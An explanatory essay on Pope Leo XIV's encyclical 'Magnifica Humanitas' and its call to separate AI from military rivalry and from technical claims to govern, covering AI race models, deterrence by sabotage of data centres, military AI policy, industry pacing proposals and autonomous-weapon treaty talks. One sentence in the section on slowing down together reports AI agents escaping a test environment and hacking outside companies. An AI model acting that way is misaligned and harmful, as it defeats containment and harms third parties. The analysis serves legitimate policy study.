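# Separating AI from military logic and from the right to govern

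## Where the idea comes from and what it claims

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), a long letter about artificial intelligence (AI) in which he called for the "disarming" of AI. He meant that AI should be free of armed competition, and that nobody should assume that controlling a powerful technology gives people the right to govern everyone else. Arms controllers, philosophers, AI researchers and legislators have defended one or the other of these claims on secular grounds, some of them long before Leo. He combined the two in a single demand, but a person can accept either and reject the other.

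*Magnifica Humanitas* is an encyclical, a letter from the pope, usually to bishops or the laity, on some matter of Catholic teaching. Maryann Cusimano Love, in the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), ranks encyclicals among the highest forms of that teaching, but their authority varies with content and circumstance, and Catholics need not treat every sentence in one as infallible. Governments and companies have no legal duty to heed one. Leo addressed this letter to everybody, Catholic or not, in the hope of advancing a discussion, so he has to rely on argument to persuade most of his intended readers.

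Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII responded to the poverty and upheaval of industrial labour. The new encyclical is 42,300 words long, according to Semafor's *Pope calls for ‘disarming’ of AI in first encyclical* (2026). Leo XIV presented it himself on 25 May in the Vatican's New Synod Hall, a task most popes have left to cardinals. In his address there, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he compared the arrival of AI to the industrial change his predecessor had faced, and thought the consequences might be greater.

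One of the speakers was Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, told the audience that all frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, work under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He included Anthropic among them. The pressures he named were the need to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He said good intentions do not remove these pressures, so the companies need outside critics. He suggested that the Church's voice would help on the subjects of the global poor, human flourishing, and what AI models are, but he did not list weapons. His admission about the pressures carries some weight because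 it reflects badly on his own industry, although a company can also improve its reputation by making it.

The invitation followed more than a decade of Minerva Dialogues, which the Church convened between AI industry leaders and religious leaders, as Love recounts in her article for the Arms Control Association. In July 2025, Nobel laureates and Catholic experts had also met in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together.

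### What paragraph 110 asks for

The demand to disarm AI stands in its most compressed form in paragraph 110, and each of its clauses needs some unpacking.

Leo wants AI out of armed competition, which he describes as military, economic and cognitive. *‘AI needs to be disarmed’*, a commentary on the encyclical, reports his warning elsewhere in the letter that easily deployed autonomous weapons make war more "feasible". The economic part covers companies and states that race each other for markets and for the lead in research. "Cognitive" probably refers to a contest over what people know, notice and believe. Leo's address supports that reading, since he told his audience that peace is at risk when technology weakens people's critical sense.

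If every contested market counts as "armed competition," the phrase is too broad to identify anything especially bad. Two firms competing to sell a better translation service, for example, are doing nothing that resembles war. The phrase remains useful if it applies only where the parties treat falling behind as a defeat and will drop precautions to avoid it. Some commercial rivalry in AI may fit that description, but surely not all of it.

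Another clause denies that technical power confers a right to govern. Technical power means the ability to shape what other people can do through control of AI models, computing power, data or expertise. Leo disputes that being able to build AI entitles people to decide how those who cannot build it will live with it. He does not dispute that some people have this power, or that they know more about AI than others do.

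Leo also objects to monopoly. This is separate from his objection to companies claiming a right to rule, since competing companies might each claim that right and a monopolist can exert similar power without claiming it. If a hospital, a school and a tax office all depend on one supplier and have no alternative, its terms of service will bind them much as a law would, even if nobody at the company wants to govern. Leo's proposals on shared data and on subsidiarity (leaving each decision to the most local body able to take it) answer this worry.

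Early news coverage tended to oversimplify the clause on regulation. *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS NewsHour, presented the encyclical as a call for robust regulation and for developers to put the common good ahead of profit. Leo does want regulation, but in paragraph 110 he calls it insufficient on its own, and the clauses about competition and monopoly help to explain why. A regulator can forbid a company to sell a model for choosing targets, or require it to publish its safety tests, but the company will still own the model, decide what the next one is like, and have the same rivals. Such rules limit particular uses of power but leave its distribution and the motives of those who hold it largely unchanged.

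### Why a "more moral AI" is not enough

The reasoning behind the demand comes earlier, in paragraphs 92 to 95 and 104 to 107. It fits Leo's general view that no technology is neutral, since each one reflects the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. He states this view in a line of the letter that Love quotes in her article for the Arms Control Association. On that view, anyone judging an AI system has to ask who made it and who paid for it, as well as how it behaves.

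Many AI developers hope to remove most of the danger by training systems to act on good values. Leo replies that a "more moral AI" is not enough if a few people define the morality. His address described algorithms that block access to healthcare, employment and security on the basis of prejudiced data. Suppose a company removes the prejudice from such a system, so that it decides who gets treatment by a careful and humane standard. The patients are better off, but they had no part in choosing the standard and cannot change it if they come to think it wrong.

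Leo's complaint makes more sense as an objection to a lack of accountability than to how few people decide. A critic can point out that a small number of people write every rule, and that a parliament of a few hundred members defines much of public morality for millions. But voters can remove legislators and courts can strike down their laws, while the users of an AI model can neither remove the people who trained it nor overturn their decisions. A company that let a representative public set its model's values, and bound itself to the result, would have met much of the objection.

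Olah agreed that choosing a model's character is a question for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large, and that those who think computer scientists can best handle such matters "are mistaken". But he also said that developers grow these systems rather than engineer them as they would a bridge, and that the systems remain partly mysterious to the people who train them. If so, the few who try to define an AI's morality may fail to instil it, which weakens the idea of a tiny group imposing its values on the world. It also doesn't support the hope that the group's good values would make outside control unnecessary.

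### Power, authority and legitimacy

The clause about governing depends on a distinction between power, authority and legitimacy that people blur in everyday speech. In a block of flats, for example, one resident may be the only person who knows how to run the boiler, so she can decide when the other flats are warm. She has power, the ability to affect what others can do or have. The residents also elect a house committee, and everyone accepts that it sets the heating hours. The committee has authority, because it holds a recognised position from which it makes rules that people treat as binding. If its chairman forged the ballots, the residents will go on obeying until someone finds out, and the committee will still have authority in practice. But it lacks legitimacy, which is being entitled to the position and to the obedience that goes with it.

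A right to govern is legitimate authority, an entitlement to make and enforce rules that bind others, as distinct from the ability to do so. The engineer's skill gives the residents a good reason to consult her, and probably to pay her, but it does not entitle her to set the heating hours. If she refuses to touch the boiler until the others agree to her hours, she is using her power to rule them without having a right to. Leo's claim about technical power has the same structure, with AI models and computing power in place of the boiler.

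A defender of the engineer would point out that if only she understands the boiler, an ignorant committee may order something that bursts the pipes, and that in an emergency most residents would want her to overrule it. Political philosophers have long disputed whether superior competence can ever give someone the right to rule, and Leo's denial does not settle the question.

### Military logic, and why the two claims are independent

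"Military logic" also has several meanings. It generally means treating AI mainly as a means of defeating rivals, which can happen in three ways that need not occur together.

The most literal form of military logic in AI is its use in weapons. The central case is the autonomous weapon system, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines as a system that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Rivalry can also drive development, as when a company that has never sold anything to an army rushes to release a model because a competitor or a foreign country is about to release one. Armed forces can also direct research by deciding which problems get funded and which results stay secret. A defence ministry does this when it funds software for sorting battlefield casualties, even though it isn't building a weapon and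 may not be racing anyone. A ban on autonomous weapons would not affect the company's rushed release or the ministry's research funding.

Leo's two claims are independent. Suppose a company refuses every military contract and has no serious competitor, but its models handle payments, medical records and benefit claims for an entire country, and ministers cannot change policy without its consent. AI in that country is free of military logic, since neither weapons nor rivalry plays any part in the company's work, but a private firm governs. Now suppose a democracy's parliament funds AI weapons, its courts review their use, and its voters can dismiss the government that ordered them. AI there serves military purposes, but nobody has mistaken technical power for a right to govern. Someone who objects to this second country needs an argument about weapons or arms races, since an argument about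 usurped authority would not apply.

Each claim could also be weakened without affecting the other. A finding that competition makes AI safer, or that a country cannot defend itself without AI weapons, would weaken only the case against military logic. A convincing argument that the most competent ought to rule would weaken only the claim about governing. Leo still has a reason to state them together, since a government or company that believes it is in a race has a ready excuse for concentrating power, and concentrated power is useful in a race. But the claim that racing and concentrated power tend to go together in practice needs its own evidence.

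### The comparison with nuclear disarmament

Leo said on 25 May that he had deliberately chosen a strong word, "disarmed", to attract attention and awaken consciences. He explained it by referring to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, which he said rests on an awareness that every great technical power can affect people's lives and so needs moral discernment and public control. He said AI now needs to be disarmed "in a similar sense", meaning freed from logics that turn it into "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

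Leo is calling for robust regulation of AI in the service of the common good, not for a halt to its development, and *‘AI needs to be disarmed’* reaches the same conclusion. He does not ask for AI to be reduced or, if possible, eliminated, as literal nuclear disarmament would do with warheads. He said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone and the common good, so his comparison covers the peaceful use of the atom as well as the bomb. A blog series by legal scholars and theologians, ICLRS's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), finds him as wary of a Luddite rejection of technology as of unlimited faith in progress.

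Leo himself stated two further limits. "Disarming, however, is not enough. We must build," he said, recalling the biblical story of Nehemiah, who gathered the people of Jerusalem to repair its ruined walls, each doing a part. Love writes that the encyclical contrasts this slow, decentralised rebuilding with the Tower of Babel, a feat of technical pride. Disarming AI would thus remove an obstacle but leave open what to make of the technology. Leo also said that the Church does not have technical answers and does not seek to displace experts. The disarmament comparison therefore supplies a moral standard and a precedent for public control, but he does not claim to know how anyone would inspect a data centre or count AI systems as inspectors count warheads.

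### Early readings

Love reads the encyclical as an arms-control document addressed to an unusually wide range of actors. In her view, the United States government has largely abdicated its part in setting AI safeguards, and Leo calls on citizens, AI builders, governments and international organisations to set them together so that a technical elite does not make the pivotal decisions. Her reading closely links the two separations, because in it the same elite both takes part in the race and seeks to rule.

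International lawyers and humanitarian groups have concentrated on the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) highlights Leo's demand that lethal decisions stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" and notes that it follows earlier Church appeals, including one by Pope Francis in 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* stresses his alarm at the claim that "might makes right" is replacing international law. It also notes his concession that self-defence "in the strictest sense" is legitimate, and his call for rigorous ethical constraints on AI in warfare. The article cites Ukraine's use of AI with autonomous weapons against the Russian invasion as legitimate defence. If Leo would accept that example, his first separation, of AI from military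 logic, must mean something closer to preventing an arms race and keeping people in control of killing than to keeping AI out of every weapon, and this weaker demand is easier to defend.

The same article supports Leo's view that just war theory, the tradition that sets conditions for going to war and for conduct within it, is now outdated. Stimson (2026), in *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory*, disagrees and holds that the theory, properly understood, restrains war and gives no licence for it. The case for disarming AI depends little on this dispute. A believer in just war theory can hold that a weapon nobody understands or controls fails the theory's own tests, which require someone to judge who is a legitimate target and how much harm is proportionate.

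These writers have commented less on the claim about governing. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, finds support for it inside the industry. She quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as calling AI companies "the next tier of risk", and reports his view that AI leaders, including himself, should not decide the technology's future.

### What needs no religious premise

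Most of the argument does not depend on theology. Whether competition pushes developers to cut corners is a question of fact, and Olah gave his own testimony on it as a scientist and company founder. The distinction between ability and entitlement belongs to political philosophy, and the residents with the boiler can see it without religious belief. The objection to a morality defined by a few rests on answerability, which democrats of any faith or none can value. On weapons, the ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) discusses the encyclical alongside the organisation's own position paper of October 2025, which calls for binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating international humanitarian law, and for strict regulation of the rest. The post also describes the delegation of killing to machines as a moral line, and cites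 the UN Secretary-General, who has used the same words.

Faith plays a larger part in Leo's account of what is at stake. He describes each person as unique and irreplaceable, free, and endowed with conscience, and a secular defender of human rights could endorse all of this. He then adds that each person is capable of seeking God and has a vocation to love and worship that no machine can replace or block. For him this explains why human dignity sets limits that no gain in efficiency or security can justify crossing. A secular reader who wants equally firm limits has to ground them in some other way, and one who weighs harms against benefits may accept weaker ones.

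People who share Leo's religion can also find the military question difficult. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a professor who directs the graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University writes that he can usually manage the tension between his profession and his faith, but that the encyclical has brought them into intense conflict.

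## How rivalry pushes AI towards military use and less safety

Governments usually describe their military use of AI as defence, and many probably mean it. An arms race can start anyway, because one country's precaution may look to another like preparation for an attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950.

### From precaution to threat

Imagine two neighbouring states, neither of which wants a war. One buys an AI system that finds flaws in software, so that its engineers can repair the programs running its power grid. The other state's spies report the purchase. Their government knows that the same system could find flaws in its own grid, but it can only guess what its neighbour's current or next government will intend. So it buys a similar system, perhaps a slightly better one to be safe. Officials in the first state know that they meant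 no harm and can think of no innocent reason for this purchase, so they order more systems. Both states have now spent a lot of money, and both grids are in more danger than before.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also assume that no authority stands above states to protect them, and that states therefore compete more to keep themselves safe than to dominate.

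Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI meets both conditions. It is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and nobody can tell from a satellite photograph of a data centre whether its machines are working on protein structures or cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues also think attackers have the advantage against power grids and similar infrastructure, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed.

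The dilemma explains why both sides arm. It takes a further argument to show why they would also be less careful.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a small mathematical model of that argument. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

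A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and call the gap between the best team and the runner-up the lead. Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader's safety will be the lead divided by e, or 1 if that comes to more than 1. They state this result briefly, but a few steps of algebra confirm it:

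- To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety to just below s − lead.
- If it does so, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − lead, so that is what overtaking is worth to it.
- If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e).
- Overtaking pays only if s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.

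If the leader is any safer than lead/e, then, the runner-up will cut corners to get past, and the leader will cut its own to stay in front. This goes on until the leader's safety has fallen to s = min(1, lead/e). At that point neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Worth of overtaking (s − 0.2) | Worth of staying behind (s(1 − e)) | Chance of disaster |
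|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, so the leader goes from reckless to perfectly safe only because the teams care less about losing.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, their formula gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five, so more competitors mean more danger. More surprisingly, when the same two teams know each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This suggests that openness alone may not calm a race. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that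 real teams might use trust and coordination to leave the equilibrium.

The model leaves out too much for its percentages to be forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues mention that it omits fuzzy information, different levels of enmity between different pairs of teams, uncertainty about how safe a project is, and a race that unfolds over time. They also exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Readers in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, raised two more omissions. A team whose AI has to work in the real world may need some kinds of safety just to be effective, so precautions don't always slow a team down. The model also has no government, and a regulator that punished careless teams would change the value of overtaking a rival, and therefore the result.

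### Rivalry as policy

The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* as a memorandum on 9 January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future" and that speed therefore wins. He wants the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting systems to act as their designers or users intend, though here the word could conceivably mean agreement between departments.

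Hegseth orders the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes suppliers' ability to meet that schedule a primary criterion in buying them. That leaves little time to learn how a new model behaves under conditions its makers never tried. He lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems face a funding review. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", and another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Future contracts must also permit any lawful use of the AI.

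Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, lists this as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, which Hegseth followed with a speech on 12 January. Such orders often meet delay and resistance, so they are better evidence of what the department's leaders want than of how its forces now use AI. Still, they match the model closely, because its leaders believe they are in a race and have decided in advance to accept less safety in exchange for speed.

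Hegseth doesn't give the total cost of all this. He points to the department's existing AI programmes, money from the One Big Beautiful Bill (the tax and spending act of 2025) and a flexible reserve, and he plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. A defence budget is therefore a poor measure of what a country spends on military AI, since the cost of training a model appears in the accounts of a company that may sell it mostly to civilians.

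China has a similar arrangement called military-civil fusion, a state policy under which civilian companies, universities and laboratories share technology and talent with the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired the Communist Party commission in charge of it since 2017. The policy is better evidence of what Beijing wants than of what Chinese firms deliver. But an American official who reads about it has grounds for treating every Chinese AI company as a possible arm of the military, and a Chinese official who reads Hegseth's memorandum can reasonably draw the same conclusion about American companies.

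In paragraph 193 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo uses the phrase "armed nation", which suits this convergence rather well. A country can be at peace while its universities, companies and investors organise more and more of their work around defeating an enemy.

### The case for staying armed

Defenders of military AI have a serious case, starting with deterrence. A state that can fight back is less likely to be attacked, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a modern force without AI would be outmatched. Ukraine, for example, gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and has used AI partly to make up the difference. Some of its drones use machine vision to stay on target after Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. If Ukraine alone had renounced such software, Russia would have gained. Since Leo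 accepts strict self-defence, this part of the case is hard to answer from within the encyclical.

A country that holds back alone loses even more if AI can decide who dominates the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI* before rejecting it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. The paper models the case for racing towards it as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The numbers only rank the outcomes. A country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer 3.

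Supporters of racing can add that AI may cure diseases and make people richer, so every year of delay also harms people. They also point out that alignment researchers need to study the most capable systems, so a general slowdown would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant some of this, but reply that a race leaves researchers less time to study those systems. If racing doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if competition keeps developers from stopping when a test finds one.

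Lowering the value of a race between both countries from 2 to 1, to reflect its dangers, makes the outcome worse but leaves racing the better choice for each country, because 1 still beats 0. That changes only if racing alone is dangerous as well. Suppose a country that races alone runs such a risk of losing control of its AI that the prize is worth 2.5 instead of 4. Each country would then rather hold back, as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A reliable way of checking on each other could give them that trust.

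The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang doubt that a voluntary moratorium on AI development would work. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the halt, and that nobody can yet verify that a rival has stopped. They also reject an American dash for a monopoly on superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly every mental task, because they think China would not sit idle while the United States built it.

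Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin with espionage, then quietly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide or defend, and that states need only recognise it. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services.

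The proposal has an advantage over a moratorium because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other, though they must still judge correctly what the others are doing. A data centre can serve consumers one day and train a new model the next, so a state that misjudges its use may attack a harmless target or miss a dangerous one. Covert sabotage is also an odd deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it partly because training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack, but a government that blames its engineers for a failed run has not learned that its rival is willing to strike. Building up cyberweapons aimed at another country's data centres, even as a precaution, can also start a security dilemma.

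AI may weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side knowing that some of the other's weapons would survive a first strike, especially those on hidden submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warn that AI might locate these weapons. A government that fears losing its arsenal has a reason to keep it ready to launch at very short notice.

### Leo's charge of false realism

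Leo and Hegseth each accuse the other side of not seeing the world as it is. Leo attacks "false realism" in paragraphs 204 and 205 of the encyclical, and Hegseth promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" in a heading of his memorandum.

In the race model, the level of enmity between rivals is a variable, and lowering it takes the chance of disaster from 80% to zero. A realist who says that rivals will always cut corners could therefore be wrong, because that claim treats enmity as fixed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. A policy that assumes the highest level of enmity may also help to produce it, since the other side will read the policy and respond.

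Realists can also overlook the danger of the race itself when they focus on the danger of losing it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials will accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

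Leo's charge is weaker against a country already under attack. Ukraine could not have made Russia less hostile by sharing its drone software. The charge seems fair when officials apply battlefield logic to relations that are still open, including much of the relationship between American and Chinese AI developers.

### Whether there is a finish line

In both the model and the argument for racing to AGI, someone wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a point at which someone has won, which is why nobody speaks of a race to have the highest national income. The only candidate they can find in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let its holder take control over everyone else. Hegseth's race "for the foreseeable future" is a rivalry with no such endpoint, in which he hopes to stay ahead indefinitely.

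They doubt that the first country to reach AGI would gain this kind of advantage. It might need to be at, say, the thirtieth level of capability while its rivals were still at the fifteenth. Such a lead is hard to keep, because spies can steal a model and competitors can imitate it by training their own on its answers (distillation). A state that thought it was about to lose permanently might also sabotage the leader or bomb its data centres. Military strength also depends on factories and large numbers of weapons, which take time to build even with better software.

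The main argument on the other side is that AI may come to do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works as well as a top researcher and a hundred times as fast. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the project would complete a decade of development in a year, and a lead of a few months could become impossible to close. This prospect is less remote than it was when Armstrong and colleagues wrote. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's code. That figure makes runaway progress hard to dismiss, though it doesn't show that anyone has reached it, since writing code is only part of research.

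If the AI race has no finish line, a country can recover from coming second in a given year, so the fear of losing is a much weaker excuse for skipping precautions. Some pressure to skip them would remain, though, and a permanent rivalry could wear down safety a little every year, with no end point at which the pressure stops.

### The attempt to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the speed of automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary and did not ask for an immediate halt, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,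 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Two of the competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed the statement, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which describes a prisoner's dilemma they are in themselves. That same month, after OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, OpenAI paused training of its own models, according to Axios. This complicates the signatories' account, because a company can evidently stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, at least after a serious enough incident. It is much less certain that a company could stop for a year.

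Dario Amodei went further in September, when he called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

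Admitting evaluators was the easiest part to promise, since a company can do it without giving up its position. The agreement between companies is harder. Amodei said that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law stops rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, backed Amodei's call. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, the race would continue where outsiders could less easily judge it.

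Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The race model partly supports this, because a bigger lead lets the leader be safer. But the restrictions may increase enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

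The replies from Washington and Beijing were discouraging. Alberto's newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", which assumes that there is a finish line. It also reports that Xi Jinping said Amodei was following a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American hegemony. Some readers outside China also doubted Amodei's motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and they took the essay for marketing. A slowdown would also suit companies that are already ahead.

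The episode is mixed evidence on whether competitors can step out of a race. The heads of rival companies agreed in public that they should slow down, which is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, since they gave up little by saying so. The binding parts of the plan needed a government, and the most important government declined. A joint slowdown may still be possible, because Trump's reply was a political choice and he or a successor could choose differently.

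In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily in the meantime. Anthropic has long pursued a "race to the top", competing at the frontier and aiming to make safety something other companies want to match. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy also gives other companies a reason to race towards superintelligence, and that a company could set the same good example from second place.

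## International rules on AI in weapons

A country that wants to leave an arms race needs assurance that its rivals will show restraint too, and a treaty is the traditional way to get it. Governments have been meeting in Geneva since 2014 to discuss rules for autonomous weapon systems. In November 2026 they extended the talks by two years without settling whether the resulting rules would be binding. Much of the dispute is about which decisions in an attack a person must still make.

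### From sensor to strike

Suppose an army's reconnaissance drone films a road near a village. Software detects a moving shape in the video and labels it a military truck, a job that analysts used to do by eye. Another program compares the sighting with intercepted phone calls, adds the truck to a list of possible targets and ranks it above the others. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, requires the attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). An officer weighs the evidence and these legal duties, approves the strike and chooses a weapon. A second drone flies to the truck, guided over the last kilometre by its own software because jamming may cut the link to the pilot. If the link holds, someone can still call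 off the attack if a school bus pulls up beside the truck.

Software could take over any of these steps, including the officer's, as it does in an autonomous weapon system. The people who use such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will hit, according to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper for the November talks. An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. For example, a ship's gun can follow a few fixed rules to fire at anything approaching on a missile-like path. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot chooses every target.

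A decision-support system finds, ranks and recommends targets but leaves a person formally in charge of the attack. Playtech.ro's *Crucea Roșie avertizează că armele autonome dezvoltate cu AI ar putea scăpa*, drawing on the Guardian, recounts that the Israeli army used AI to draw up target lists in Gaza much faster than analysts could have alone. Human rights groups pointed out that the dead included civilians and people whose links to armed groups were unclear.

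How much the person in charge really decides depends on the time and evidence available. If a program proposes 100 targets a day to an officer who works ten hours, she has six minutes for each. At 1,000 targets a day, she has 36 seconds. If she also has only the program's own summary, she can approve or reject a target but can hardly investigate it. Rules on autonomous weapons would not apply to her, since she approves every strike. Yet she may contribute less to the outcome than a sailor who sets an automatic gun to guard an empty stretch of sea for an hour.

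Drones like Ukraine's, which can finish an attack after their signal is jammed, fall in between. If the pilot picks a tank and the software only follows it, the pilot has selected the target. But if the software loses the tank in smoke and locks on to the nearest similar vehicle, it has selected a new target itself. Both could happen on the same flight.

### The two-part rule

Many governments, like the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," said Cordula Droege, who directs the ICRC's work on international law, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

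The treaty would ban weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. An officer who doesn't know what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether the harm to civilians will be proportionate, so she cannot use it lawfully even if she means well. It would also ban weapons that target people directly. A soldier becomes an unlawful target the moment he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a fighter without a uniform may look just like a shepherd with a rifle. Sensors can recognise a tank or a missile much more easily, and its military character doesn't change suddenly.

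Armies could still use other autonomous weapons, within limits on the kind of target, the place, the duration and the supervision. The ship's gun, for example, is fairly safe if it can fire only at incoming missiles, over open sea, for an hour, while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. The same gun with the same software would be far more dangerous if the crew left it running unattended for a month beneath an airline route. The limits make the result predictable by controlling the surroundings as well as the machine.

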